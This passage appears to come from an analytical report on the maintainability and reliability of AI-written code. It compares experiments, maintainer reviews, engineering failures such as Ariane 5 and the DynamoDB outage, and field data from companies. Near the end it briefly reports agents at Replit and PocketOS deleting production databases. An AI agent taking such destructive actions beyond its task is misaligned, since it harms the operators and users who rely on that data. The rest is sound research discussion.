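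Patel and colleagues deleted the bodies of certain functions in that code and asked an agent to rewrite them from a detailed description. This gave them two versions of the project, one with the developers' functions and one with the agent's. The agent then tried to resolve the original issue in each version. They counted a task only if the agent's functions passed all the existing tests and did not already resolve the issue, so the two versions behaved the same on those tests at the start.

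The table shows how the success rate changed, in percentage points, when a model worked on agent code instead of human code. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual consist of bug fixes, while FeatBench consists of new features. SWE-bench Pro contains larger jobs of both kinds, as well as refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

| Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
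|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Models did worse on agent code in 12 of the 16 comparisons, by up to 13.1 points. Some figures come from very few tasks. The FeatBench row covers only 16 tasks, so GPT-5's loss of 12.5 points is a net difference of two tasks, and Claude's gain is a difference of one.

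In the pooled results, an agent succeeded on one version of a project and failed on the other in 454 cases. It succeeded on the human version in about 292 of them (64.3%) and on the agent version in about 162 (35.7%). Luck must account for many of these cases, because each model tried each version only once and agents' results vary from run to run, but luck alone would have split them about evenly.

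The average loss was largest for refactoring, at 8.2 points, compared with 6.3 for new features and 4.1 for bug fixes. This makes sense if the agents' code has a worse structure, since refactoring depends on structure more than the other tasks do. But there were only 70 refactoring tasks, and the results differed between models. GLM 4.7 lost 15.7 points, while GPT-5 gained 2.9.

### Small changes in behaviour

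To find out what made the difference, Patel and colleagues took the cases with different outcomes and tried to predict which version had won. They used logistic regression, which models the probability p that the human version won as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …,

where each x is a feature of the code or the task. The number e^β for a feature is its odds ratio, the factor by which the odds change when the feature goes up by one unit.

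Differences in standard measures of maintainability (cyclomatic complexity, nesting and length) between the agent's rewritten functions and the developers' did not predict which version would win. The human version was more likely to win when the agent had changed how its functions check their input or handle errors (an odds ratio of 1.83, which would raise an even chance to 65%). It was also more likely to win when the agent's later fix added more code to its own version than to the developers', and when the task was easier.

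Suppose the developers' function stops with an error when a setting is missing, while the agent's version silently uses a default value. If no existing test covers a missing setting, both versions pass. A user then asks for a clear message whenever a setting is missing. In the developers' version, the agent can catch the error and print the message. Its own version raises no error, and the agent may not detect that a setting is missing. Measures of size and complexity won't find the problem, because the agent's code is neither longer nor more tangled than the original.

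A predictor isn't necessarily a cause, though, and the full statistical model explained only a small part of the variation. Patel and colleagues used another language model to trace 262 failures on agent code that differed from the developers' in more than style. The difference remained after the second task in 85.9% of cases but led to the failed test in only 20.6%, which leaves most of the failures unexplained. The labels for input checks and error handling also came from a language model, although a person who audited 50 of them agreed with 48.

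CodeThread gave the agent almost no room for design, because the developers had already chosen the names, inputs and place in the program of the functions it filled in. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether an agent can choose a good architecture, which is the main issue for people who think system engineering needs general intelligence. It also tested models from 2025 and early 2026, all older than the GPT-6 and Claude Fable models.

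### Faults that pass from one change to the next

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) followed agents through three successive changes to the same project. The 100 sequences of changes came from the histories of 50 Python projects. For the second and third changes, the agent worked once from the developers' version of the project and once from its own, with the same instructions and tests. CodeThread required the agent's code to pass the existing tests before the second task began, but this study did not, so an agent working from its own version had to deal with any faults it had introduced, as it would in practice.

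Pan and colleagues also replayed the developers' own changes in order, to make sure that a correct solution to one task wouldn't break the tests for another. They retired the tests for any earlier behaviour that a developer had deliberately changed. If an earlier test failed during the experiment, the fault was therefore in the agent's code.

Pan and colleagues ran five coding agents with two language models each, which gave 1,996 pairs of attempts. Agents succeeded 5.6 percentage points less often when they built on their own code (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2), and all ten combinations of agent and model did worse. At the first change, where both attempts start from identical code, the difference was only 1.8 points, in the opposite direction. When the researchers also required all the earlier tests to pass, the 5.6-point gap grew to 14.0 points.

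Nearly all of that gap came from faults left over from earlier tasks. In two-thirds of cases, the agent's version of the project was already failing tests from earlier changes when the next task began. Only 1.9% of the attempts that started from such a version ended with every test passing. In one project, a library that reads lists of code changes, the agent's first change split the input into lines and failed that task's tests. The agent could solve the next task when it started from the developers' version, but when it started from its own, it reused the faulty code and failed.

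The disadvantage disappeared when the agent's version passed all the earlier tests and the next task still needed doing. In these cases, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code than on the developers', with a confidence interval from −0.5 to +6.1, so the true difference may be zero. Pan and colleagues conclude that agents pass on bugs to later agents, rather than badly organised code.

This seems to contradict CodeThread, where agents did worse on agent code that had passed its tests. The size of the jobs may explain part of the difference. The median project in Pan and colleagues' study had 1,744 lines, and the median change altered 17 lines in a single file, so a bad design had little chance to do harm. CodeThread's largest average losses were on SWE-bench Pro, where a typical solution touches about five files.

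The tests may also matter. Pan and colleagues had reviewers confirm that every hidden test followed from the instructions. Patel and colleagues used the benchmarks' existing tests, most of which developers had written for their own version of the code. Such a test might expect a particular kind of error just because the developers' function raised it. An agent's version would then fail for reasons unrelated to how easy it is to maintain. If this happened often, CodeThread overstates the problem.

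The newer result supports people who rely on checking. If an agent's small changes pass the right tests, other agents can apparently build on them as easily as on human code. But the agents in this experiment couldn't see the tests, and they usually left something broken. A team that added tests to the project's own suite for each change would catch such faults before the next one, provided the tests covered the behaviour that mattered.

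### What maintainers would accept

The maintainers of an open-source project, who decide which contributions to include, consider whether a change passes tests, whether it fits the design, and whether they can maintain it. In March 2026, METR (2026) published an experiment in which maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 patches by AI models and 47 by people. The projects were scikit-learn, a machine-learning library; Sphinx, a documentation tool; and pytest, a testing tool.

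The projects had already accepted all the human patches, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them in the study. They knew that people had written some of the patches but didn't know which. The maintainers were evidently strict or inconsistent, so METR adjusted for this by expressing each model's acceptance rate as a share of the human rate. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, for example, the model's adjusted score would be 34/68, or 50%.

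After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the code than when automatic tests did. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The adjusted gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, so it partly reflects how demanding each project is. Maintainers sometimes reviewed several solutions to the same issue, but METR found no sign that this made them harsher or more lenient.

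The gap looks even larger when expressed as time horizons. On these tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when its work was graded by the tests and about eight minutes when it was graded by the maintainers. METR considers these estimates less stable than its usual ones, because most of the tasks were similar in length, but is confident that tests overstate the horizon by a large factor.

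METR warns against treating the gap as a fundamental limit on what the models can do. Human contributors normally revise a patch after review, but the models submitted each patch once and could not respond to criticism. Many of the rejected patches were close to acceptable. When METR counted as accepted every patch that maintainers rated more than 80% of the way to acceptance, the unadjusted gap shrank from 34.9 points to 23.8. The newest model in the study was from September 2025, and the study was too small to show whether the gap was growing or shrinking.

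Maintainers' opinions are also only a forecast of how a change will turn out. Maintainers know their projects and have lived with the results of earlier decisions, so their forecast should be more reliable than a complexity score. But METR didn't test whether the patches maintainers accepted were easier to build on than the ones they rejected.

Some newer benchmarks are designed to score this kind of judgment. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, gives results from July 2026 with and without points for taste and design. GPT-5.5 solved 56.8% of the tasks by the basic standard but only 15.9% by the stricter one, while Fable 5 solved 46.5% and 29.1%. (The 34.7% mentioned earlier for Fable 5 comes from a later leaderboard.) So a model that passes more tests doesn't always write more code that an experienced engineer would approve of, and a team choosing a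 model by its test scores could pick the wrong one.

Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes the first version of the company's benchmark. More than 20 maintainers took part, and each task required about 40 hours of work to prepare. Opus 4.8 scored highest on the 50 hardest tasks, at 13.4%. Cognition chose which tasks counted as hardest, so the figure is more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often agents write acceptable code.

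### Longer histories and human maintainers

*SlopCodeBench*, CodeThread and METR's review all indicate that tests for the immediate task make agents' code look better than it is. None of them shows that the code becomes unworkable. In the most direct comparisons, later agents scored an average of four to eight points lower when they built on agent code, depending on the kind of task, and this drop can disappear when the earlier code has no known faults.

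These experiments were all far shorter than the life of a real system. The longest sequences had eight stages, and an agent spent between a few minutes and half an hour on each. Naur's compiler took about ten years to lose its structure. The experiments were too short to show whether a loss of five points per change would stay at five points or become serious over hundreds of changes, with each change making the next harder.

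None of these studies had people maintain agents' code, either. METR's maintainers read the patches but didn't build on them, and in the other studies an agent made every later change. Patel and colleagues left out human maintainers because they would have had to recruit many developers. People might find agents' code harder to work with than agents do, because duplicated and tangled code takes them longer to work through and they didn't write it. But they might notice a missing error check that an agent would overlook.

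The experiments also leave the original argument about general intelligence mostly untested. A test would have to compare agents' work on unusual systems with their work on conventional ones. Orlanski and colleagues include some new kinds of program in *SlopCodeBench* but don't make that comparison.

*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study that would cover longer histories. The researchers will draw on 450 established open-source projects, have agents redo changes that developers made before 2021, and compare how quickly the code declines from one release to the next. They have no results yet.

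The plan has two weaknesses. It judges the code mainly by automatic measures of complexity, duplication and rule violations, and such measures predicted little about later success in CodeThread or *SlopCodeBench*. It also gives the agent the developers' code at the start of each change, so the agent won't have to work with the results of its own earlier decisions.

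## How human-engineered systems become reliable, and how they fail

General intelligence is not sufficient for sound software. Every human software team has it, yet the quality of what they build varies enormously. Erosion rose over time in only about half of the human projects that Orlanski and colleagues followed, and METR's maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human patches. Testing and proof found 160 defects even in the work of seL4's skilled programmers.

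General intelligence may be necessary for reliable software even if it doesn't explain why some human teams succeed and others fail, just as a restaurant kitchen needs running water even though good and bad kitchens both have it. Every human team has had general intelligence, so the history of human software has no examples of what happens without it. That history can still show what else reliability requires, and how much reliability depends on judgment.

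### The Space Shuttle's flight software

According to the National Academies' *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996), the Shuttle's main program handled everything from engine throttling to landing guidance, even when astronauts were flying by hand. IBM put identical copies on four synchronised computers. A separate backup program ran on a fifth, and no crew had ever needed to switch to it in flight.

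*They Write the Right Stuff* (Fishman, 1996) reports that the last three versions of the Shuttle's 420,000-line program had one error each. The last 11 versions had 17 errors in total, while Fishman put the figure for a commercial program of similar complexity at 5,000. These numbers make the Shuttle software look slightly more reliable than it was. Zelkowitz and Rus (2004) count 22 versions up to 1999, each with changes for the next mission, so much of the code in any version had already been through earlier checks. The Shuttle also flew only a few times a year, so errors had fewer chances to show up than in a program with millions of users.

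The engineers planned each change in detail before writing any code. One group wrote the code and a separate group tried to find faults in it, and managers encouraged the rivalry. A database recorded every change and error. Evarts's *Space Shuttle Software*, summarising Fishman's account, reports that the group responded to errors by fixing the process rather than blaming a person.

To do that, the engineers had to know how each error had got through. Orr (2015) explains that for every error that could have killed a crew, they tracked when someone introduced it and when someone found it. Every inspection and test between those two dates had missed the error. If a wrong unit of measurement had passed a design review and two tests, for example, the engineers could correct the unit and also change the review and tests to catch similar errors.

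All this was expensive. C2 Wiki's *They Write The Right Stuff* reports that the group had 260 people, a budget of $35 million a year, and more than 40,000 pages of specifications. The budget works out to about $83 a year per line of code. NASA had initially expected to spend $20 million on the software, but spent about $200 million getting to the first flight. Between 1975 and 1981, NASA and its contractors changed the requirements more than 2,000 times, so even this project could not settle in advance what to build.

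The process did not catch everything, either. *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* (Garman, 1981) describes how the first launch attempt failed in April 1981. About 20 minutes before the scheduled lift-off, the crew and technicians tried to start the backup program. The main program was already running on the other four computers, and a small bug that appeared only when the two programs had to work together kept the backup from starting properly.

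A machine could follow many of the group's rules, probably more consistently than people, who get tired and skip steps. It could refuse any change that a second reviewer had not inspected, record the reason for every edit, and search the whole program for copies of a newly found mistake. The written records would also help an agent with its worst handicap, because they contain reasons that nobody can recover from code alone.

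Other parts of the process depended on judgment about the whole system. The engineers kept talking to their customer until they clearly understood what it wanted. They also had to work out which weakness in the process an error revealed, which they couldn't do by following a checklist. Zelkowitz and Rus describe how the engineers even had to decide whether to fix a minor defect at all. A correction could introduce something worse, so they had to weigh the harm from the known defect against the risk of the change. Comparing the two estimates is simple, but estimating the risk requires understanding what else in the program the correction might disturb.

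The Shuttle group shows that a strict process can make reliability depend much less on any one programmer's talent. But people who knew the program deeply designed that process and kept revising it. Nobody has measured how much of the low error rate came from the process and how much came from their knowledge.

### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on June 4, 1996, 39 seconds after the command to ignite its main engine. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to software from the rocket's predecessor, Ariane 4.

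The software belonged to the unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement. One part of it aligned the unit before launch and, on Ariane 4, kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. This let the launch team restart the countdown quickly if it stopped at the last moment, which had happened once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature. The engineers kept it anyway, apparently because they didn't want to change software that worked.

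During alignment, the software converted a number related to horizontal velocity into an integer format with a maximum value. On Ariane 4, the number never came close to that maximum in the first 40 seconds of flight. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the number exceeded it. The specification required the unit to shut down its processor after any such error, on the assumption that the hardware had failed and a backup could take over. But the backup ran the same software and had shut down for the same reason a twentieth of a second earlier. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

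The engineers had found seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the load on the processor, believing that those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The Board found no justification for this decision in the code. The project's partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

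The engineers needed to know that the safety margin depended on Ariane 4's trajectory. The Board concluded that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the fault, and simulations after the accident reproduced it. The engineers had planned to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 they decided to use software stand-ins instead. The unit's specification left out Ariane 5's trajectory, so its testers were not required to try it.

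Formal verification might also have raised the question, because proving that the conversion could never fail would have required someone to state a maximum horizontal velocity and say where the number came from. The Board's remedies included putting trajectory data into specifications and tests, and giving the documents that justify a design the same attention as the code. Naur would have approved of the second remedy, though he doubted that documents could ever be enough.

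### Amazon's DynamoDB disruption

Many companies, and many of Amazon's other cloud services, depend on DynamoDB, a database service. Late on October 19, 2025, programs became unable to connect to it in Amazon's Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* attributes the failure to a race condition, a fault whose effect depends on the order in which simultaneous processes finish.

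Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. A component called the Planner regularly produces a new plan for directing traffic to DynamoDB. Three copies of another component, the Enactor, apply the plans independently, so that the others can continue if one fails. Before an Enactor starts, it checks once that its plan is newer than the last one applied.

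1. One Enactor made the check and then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The first Enactor, whose check was now out of date, replaced the new plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor began its routine clean-up and deleted the old plan, which removed every address for DynamoDB in the region.

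The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to fix it by hand. They identified the source within 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but the disruption continued until 2:20 that afternoon, mostly because of problems with EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual computers.

EC2's management software keeps a "lease" on each physical server and uses DynamoDB to renew it every few minutes. During the disruption the leases ran out. When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to renew so many at once that attempts timed out before it could complete them and went back into the queue. If it can process r leases a minute and an attempt times out after T minutes, it can keep up with about r × T waiting leases. With far more than that, it spends most of its time on attempts that are about to time out. AWS had no established procedure for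 this. Its engineers eventually limited new work and restarted some of the management computers to clear their queues.

To prevent the first failure, a designer had to notice that a plan could pass its check and become obsolete before the Enactor applied it. This kind of mistake is well known, and a careful reviewer, human or AI, could have recognised it without much originality. A test that paused one Enactor while another finished could also have found it. Ordinary tests would probably have missed it, because triggering it required a long delay that ended just as the clean-up began.

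Preventing the second failure required knowing how EC2 would behave if a very large number of leases expired together. AWS had tested EC2 at large scale before the disruption, and afterwards it began building further tests of this recovery process. To write those tests earlier, somebody would have had to imagine that many leases expiring at once.

### Microsoft's November 2026 outage

On November 12, 2026, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft services failed around the world. The outage lasted almost 24 hours, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Many programmers were using AI to write code by then, so AI may have contributed to the faulty change, but Microsoft's people and procedures were responsible for it.

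*Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the change was an update to the servers that direct traffic to the services. The update passed load tests in July and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. But it contained a flaw that caused lock contention, in which many parts of a program wait for something that only one of them can use at a time. Under enough load, the waiting used up a server's processor time and memory.

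Microsoft (2026) lists three conditions that together triggered the bug. Maintenance had taken some servers out of service, Teams traffic had moved to the servers that also handle email, and North American traffic was at its daily peak. Without the bug, the system could have coped with all three. *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (Spiker, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Charles Lamanna put the missing capacity at nearly 14%. With the same traffic spread over the remaining 86% of servers, each would handle about 16% more.

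When a server stopped responding, the system sent its traffic to the remaining servers, which made them more likely to fail too. Within two hours, more than 80% were unresponsive. Restarted servers failed again under the waiting traffic. Engineers normally respond by undoing the latest update, but The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026) explains that undoing recent updates had no effect because the bug was months old. The engineers had to write a fix and install it on large groups of servers while those servers were offline.

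Microsoft's engineers didn't know how the July update would behave on powerful machines under this mix of traffic. They had concentrated their load tests on older, weaker hardware, which makes sense when the weakest machines fail first, but this bug was worse on newer machines with more processor cores. A load test on those machines with realistic traffic could have revealed it. But a company can't test every combination of hardware, traffic and missing capacity. Ten kinds of server, 20 traffic patterns and five levels of capacity make 1,000 combinations. Someone has to choose which to test, or a program can keep trying random ones, as Centaur's computers did with processor tests.

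Tests could have exposed all three faults, but only if someone had first doubted a reasonable assumption about the rest of the system. The engineers had enough general intelligence to do that and still didn't. More intelligence would therefore not by itself prevent such failures in AI-produced software, nor would more tests unless they covered the conditions that trigger them.

### What a fair comparison needs

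Three famous failures and one famous success don't show how reliable human teams usually are. To compare people with AI, researchers would have to study the same kind of software from both. A compiler has a precise specification and large test suites, whereas a payroll system depends on the habits of a particular office. If agents wrote the compiler and people wrote the payroll system, a difference in faults could come entirely from the task.

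Budgets matter just as much, because the Shuttle group spent about $83 per line every year, while the models' work on Carlini's compiler cost about 20 cents per line in total. If the Shuttle's software is more reliable, the cause could be human judgment or the greater spending on checks. Nobody has published a trial that gave agents a budget for inspection and testing as large as the Shuttle's.

Both sides also need the same review, and the same chance to revise their work after it.

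The software then has to spend enough time in use. If a system fails at random at an average rate of λ times a day, the chance that it runs for t days without a failure is

e^(−λt),

which falls to 5% when λ is about 3/t. A hundred days without a failure therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above roughly one failure every 33 days. Even that assumes that conditions stay the same, and Microsoft's update ran for about that long before conditions changed.

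The right human standard depends on who would otherwise do the work. In 1996, the Shuttle group was one of only four organisations with the top rating on a widely used scale of software processes. It is a reasonable standard for flight control, but a shop that needs a new website would probably hire an ordinary contractor. Researchers also struggle to find out how good typical teams are. The open-source projects they can study are often ones that have survived, which makes human work look better than it is. Outage reports have the opposite bias, because they leave out systems that kept running.

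A purely human control group is also becoming harder to find. Researchers could pay teams to work without AI and randomly assign the same requests to those teams and to agents. Otherwise they have to rely on older code, as Coppola and colleagues plan to do with changes from before 2021.

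## What AI-written code has done in production

Companies have been running agent-written code since 2025, and their records show what happens after a change passes its tests and reaches users. These records are harder to interpret than the experiments, because companies didn't assign the work at random and people stayed involved throughout. The most careful study of them covers one company.

### A company that doubled its output

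*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests, or proposed code changes, made between January 2024 and April 2026 by 802 developers at a mid-sized firm that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month. The average active developer proposed 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the firm was labelling about 90% of changes as AI-authored.

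Developers started using AI in different months. He and colleagues could therefore compare each developer's record before and after the start, and subtract the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. For reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, their model was

R_it = α_i + βA_it + γM_t + ε_it,

where R_it is the share of developer i's changes in month t that were reverts and α_i is that developer's usual level. A_it is 1 in months when the developer used AI, M_t is 1 after the June announcement, and ε_it is chance variation. The estimate of β was −0.004, so the share of reverts was 0.4 percentage points lower in months with AI, a difference small enough to be luck. Across the whole company, the share also declined slightly.

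Human review declined over the same period. The number of changes rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The share covered by AI reviewers rose from about 19% to 84%. If human reviewers had been catching many serious faults, the decline in human review should have led to more reverts. Either the AI reviewers caught most of the same faults, or the revert rate is a poor way to detect them.

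### What a revert rate misses

Engineers can fix a faulty change with another change instead of undoing it. At the level of AI use this company reached in April 2026, bug fixes per developer grew an estimated 2.6-fold, while all changes grew 1.8-fold. This means fixes rose from about 14% of a developer's changes to about 20%. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. AI tools also title changes more consistently, which makes their fixes easier to recognise, but this doesn't seem to explain the whole increase.

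The researchers looked at what happened in the week after each change. Developers who submitted AI-labelled changes were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code, and 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there. They seem to have been busier in general, rather than fixing bugs disproportionately often. The test is coarse because it can't show whether a fix touched the same file as the earlier change.

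The revert share also compares each month's reverts with the same month's changes, but many reverts undo older work. The company's volume of changes grew by an average of about 9% a month. If a typical revert comes a month after the faulty change, the share will look about 8% lower than it would at a steady volume.

Changes with the AI label were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones. This doesn't show that AI-written changes are undone less often.

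Some faults don't show up in any of these counts. Microsoft's faulty update of July 2026 caused no outage until November, so a revert rate for July would have counted it as a success. The rate also gives a misspelled label the same weight as lost customer data, and it leaves out code that works but is hard to change. He and colleagues read their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and the data support little more than that.

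### More code than releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied far more people but measured quality even less directly. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier, which made hidden AI use less likely to distort the comparison. For developers who had adopted every type of tool up to autonomous agents, commits (saved batches of code changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects they worked on by 50%, and releases by only 30%.

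Their explanation is that each stage of software production combines the output of the stage before with human effort, and neither can easily replace the other. If the earlier stage produces A times as much and human effort stays the same, the later stage's output grows by a factor of

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ measures how heavily the later stage depends on the earlier one, and σ measures how easily more input from the earlier stage can substitute for human effort. The autocomplete data fit best with θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so ρ = −3. Doubling the code then raises the next stage's output by about 43%. Even an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 59%, because people still have to review and assemble the code. The model is highly simplified, and newer agents also do some of the work at later stages.

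These results mainly measure productivity, since a release counts once however well it works. The gap between commits and releases could be good for soundness if developers spend the time finding faults, but it could equally come from meetings or abandoned projects.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at app stores. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total use of new apps didn't grow. During 2025, the share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Poor quality might explain this, but so might people's limited time to try new apps.

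### Changes in the code itself

LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) describes a study by GitClear, a company that sells code analysis tools, which looked for signs of decay in 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. Duplication, measured as runs of five or more meaningful lines that repeat existing ones, rose by 81%. Moved code, which GitClear treats as a sign that programmers are reorganising and reusing existing code, fell by 70%. Changes to code untouched for over a year fell by 74%, and new code called existing functions 35% less often.

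GitClear found that error-masking code became 47% more common. It counts code that catches an error and carries on, operators that return nothing when data is missing, and placeholder functions. Some of this is good practice, since a program shouldn't crash because a customer has no middle name. It does harm when it hides a fault that somebody needed to see. In Patel and colleagues' experiment, changes in how functions check input and handle errors were among the few signs that predicted later problems, so this measure deserves more attention than most.

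GitClear's figures compare periods, and AI wasn't the only thing that changed between them. A quarter of the commits showed signs of AI assistance. If the other three-quarters had kept moving code at the old rate, moved code per commit would have fallen by at most 25%, even if the AI-assisted commits moved none. A 70% fall would mean that the AI-assisted commits were much larger than the rest, that GitClear missed many of them, or that people also changed how they worked. Harding, GitClear's chief executive, told LeadDev that duplication had recently grown more slowly.

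*State of Software 2026*, by Software Improvement Group, another company that sells code analysis, also finds more maintainability problems in AI-generated code than in human code. However, He et al. cite a controlled experiment in which developers found code co-written with AI no harder to extend. The decay in GitClear's data is probably real, but the data don't show how much of it AI caused or whether it has led to more failures.

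### Delivery stability

The DORA research programme, whose yearly reports Google has published, has surveyed software teams for years. It calls delivery unstable when releases often need immediate repair, or when teams often have to make unplanned releases to fix problems users have run into. This measure is closer to soundness than a count of duplicated lines, because it concerns failures in use.

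The 2024 edition of Google's survey report associated every 25% increase in AI use with 7.2% more instability, according to LeadDev. In the survey for the 2025 edition, *State of AI-assisted Software Development*, which ran in June and July 2025, 95% of respondents relied on AI and 30% had little or no trust in the code it produced. RedMonk (2025), an analyst firm, quotes the finding that of two people with the same traits, environment and processes, the one who uses more AI will report more instability, but will also report being more effective and working for a better-performing organisation.

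DORA's newest report, from May 2026, covers the return on investment in AI and, according to LeadDev, again associates AI use with instability. DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026) summarises it as a warning that AI "just scales your problems" in organisations without good engineering practices. But Faros, which sells tools for measuring engineering work, found in its *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) that quality fell just as much in organisations whose practices had been strong before AI.

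DORA's surveys cover a longer period than most other evidence on this subject, but they rely on what people remember and report. They also can't show what causes what, since teams under pressure to ship quickly may both use more AI and break more things.

CircleCI's automatic records don't rely on people's memory. O'Reilly reports that the company looked at 28 million runs of the automatic process that builds and tests a change. Activity rose 59%, but the median team got 7% less through to its main version of the code. Only 70.8% of builds succeeded, the lowest share in five years. A failed build means a check stopped a change before release, so these figures show more faulty proposals but not necessarily more faulty software.

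### Surveys that blame AI for outages

Several companies published alarming surveys in 2026. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports one by Undo, which sells debugging tools. In July and August, Undo surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders who worked on complex, mission-critical software at large US and British companies. Of these, 81% said their organisation had had a production incident or outage "linked to" its use of AI coding tools in the past six months.

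Other sponsors used different people and different wording:

| Sponsor and what it sells | Sample | Headline result |
|---|---|---|
| Qodo's *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident* (2026); code review | 500 US engineers and engineering leaders, March 2026 | 89% of organisations had at least one "AI-related" production incident; one in four had a complete outage "directly caused" by AI code |
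| Lightrun's *The State of AI-Powered Engineering 2026* (2026); debugging of live systems | 200 leaders in operations and reliability | 43% of AI-generated code needs manual debugging in production |
| New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026); monitoring | Technology leaders | "78% more incidents" |

New Relic's headline is misleading because the 78% of survey respondents who reported more incidents could each have meant just one extra incident a year.

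A figure like Undo's 81% sounds like a failure rate, but it depends heavily on the size of the company. If each AI-assisted change has a probability p of causing an incident, the chance of at least one incident in n changes is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a company makes 10,000 such changes in six months and one in 6,000 causes an incident, its chance of having at least one incident is 81%. If it made only 500 changes of the same quality, the chance would be about 8%. To turn the survey's answer into a rate, we'd need to know how many changes each company made and how many incidents it had.

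We'd also need respondents to answer the same question about human-written code. Large companies had outages long before they used agents, and most leaders could probably remember one "linked to" code that a person wrote. That phrase may also cover bad advice from an agent during a repair, as well as a fault in AI-written code. All the sponsors sell something that a worried engineering leader might buy, which is a reason to want the full questionnaire and the raw counts before relying on the results. The surveys do establish that many experienced people believe AI code has caused them trouble.

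### Incidents traced to AI-written code

An operator's own investigation is better evidence than a survey, but it rarely establishes whether a person or an AI wrote the faulty code. Amazon's account of the DynamoDB failure and Microsoft's account of its November outage explain how the faults worked but don't cover authorship. Press reports are often vaguer. Fortune (2026), for example, presents Amazon's troubles early that year as a sign that large companies with old, complex systems will find it harder to benefit from AI coding. The warning is reasonable, but the article doesn't identify a faulty change.

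Bun remains the clearest documented case. Agents wrote all the code of its Rust version, so the 19 regressions that Sumner listed certainly came from AI-written code. The list is useful for learning how such code fails, and it comes from a project whose owner looked hard for faults and published them. We can't use it to estimate how often similar projects fail, since companies with worse results may not have published them.

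Other incidents involve agents that act on a live system. LeadDev mentions cases at Replit and PocketOS in which agents deleted production databases. These failures are serious, but they concern how much access people gave the agents, and the code the agents had written could still have been sound.

Authorship will also become less informative as AI writes more code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI was writing about 90% of changes by April 2026. If AI-written and human-written changes were equally likely to fail, AI would still have written about 90% of the faulty ones. A list of incidents involving AI code would therefore grow quickly even if that code were no worse than human code.

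### Security

The field evidence is weakest on security. Reverts, unstable releases and remembered outages reflect only faults that somebody has noticed, and a program can contain a serious vulnerability for years without failing. Error-masking code is one reason for concern, because a program that catches an error while checking a user's permissions and then carries on may let the wrong person in without crashing.

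Counting the warnings from an automatic scanner would help only a little, because scanners look for known patterns and raise false alarms. In a fair comparison, skilled attackers would try to break into programs written by people and by agents without knowing which were which. The comparison would count weaknesses per program as well as per line, because agents that write twice as many lines for the same job could introduce fewer weaknesses per line and still more in total.

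### Why the comparisons are hard to read

In most field data, AI code and human code differ in much more than who wrote them, and they often get different amounts of review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public projects from 224 organisations, mostly AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the changes without traces of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Both kinds of change also get less scrutiny than before. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level on AI-assisted changes and to 46% on the others. If AI code has more faults, this could therefore be partly because people check it less.

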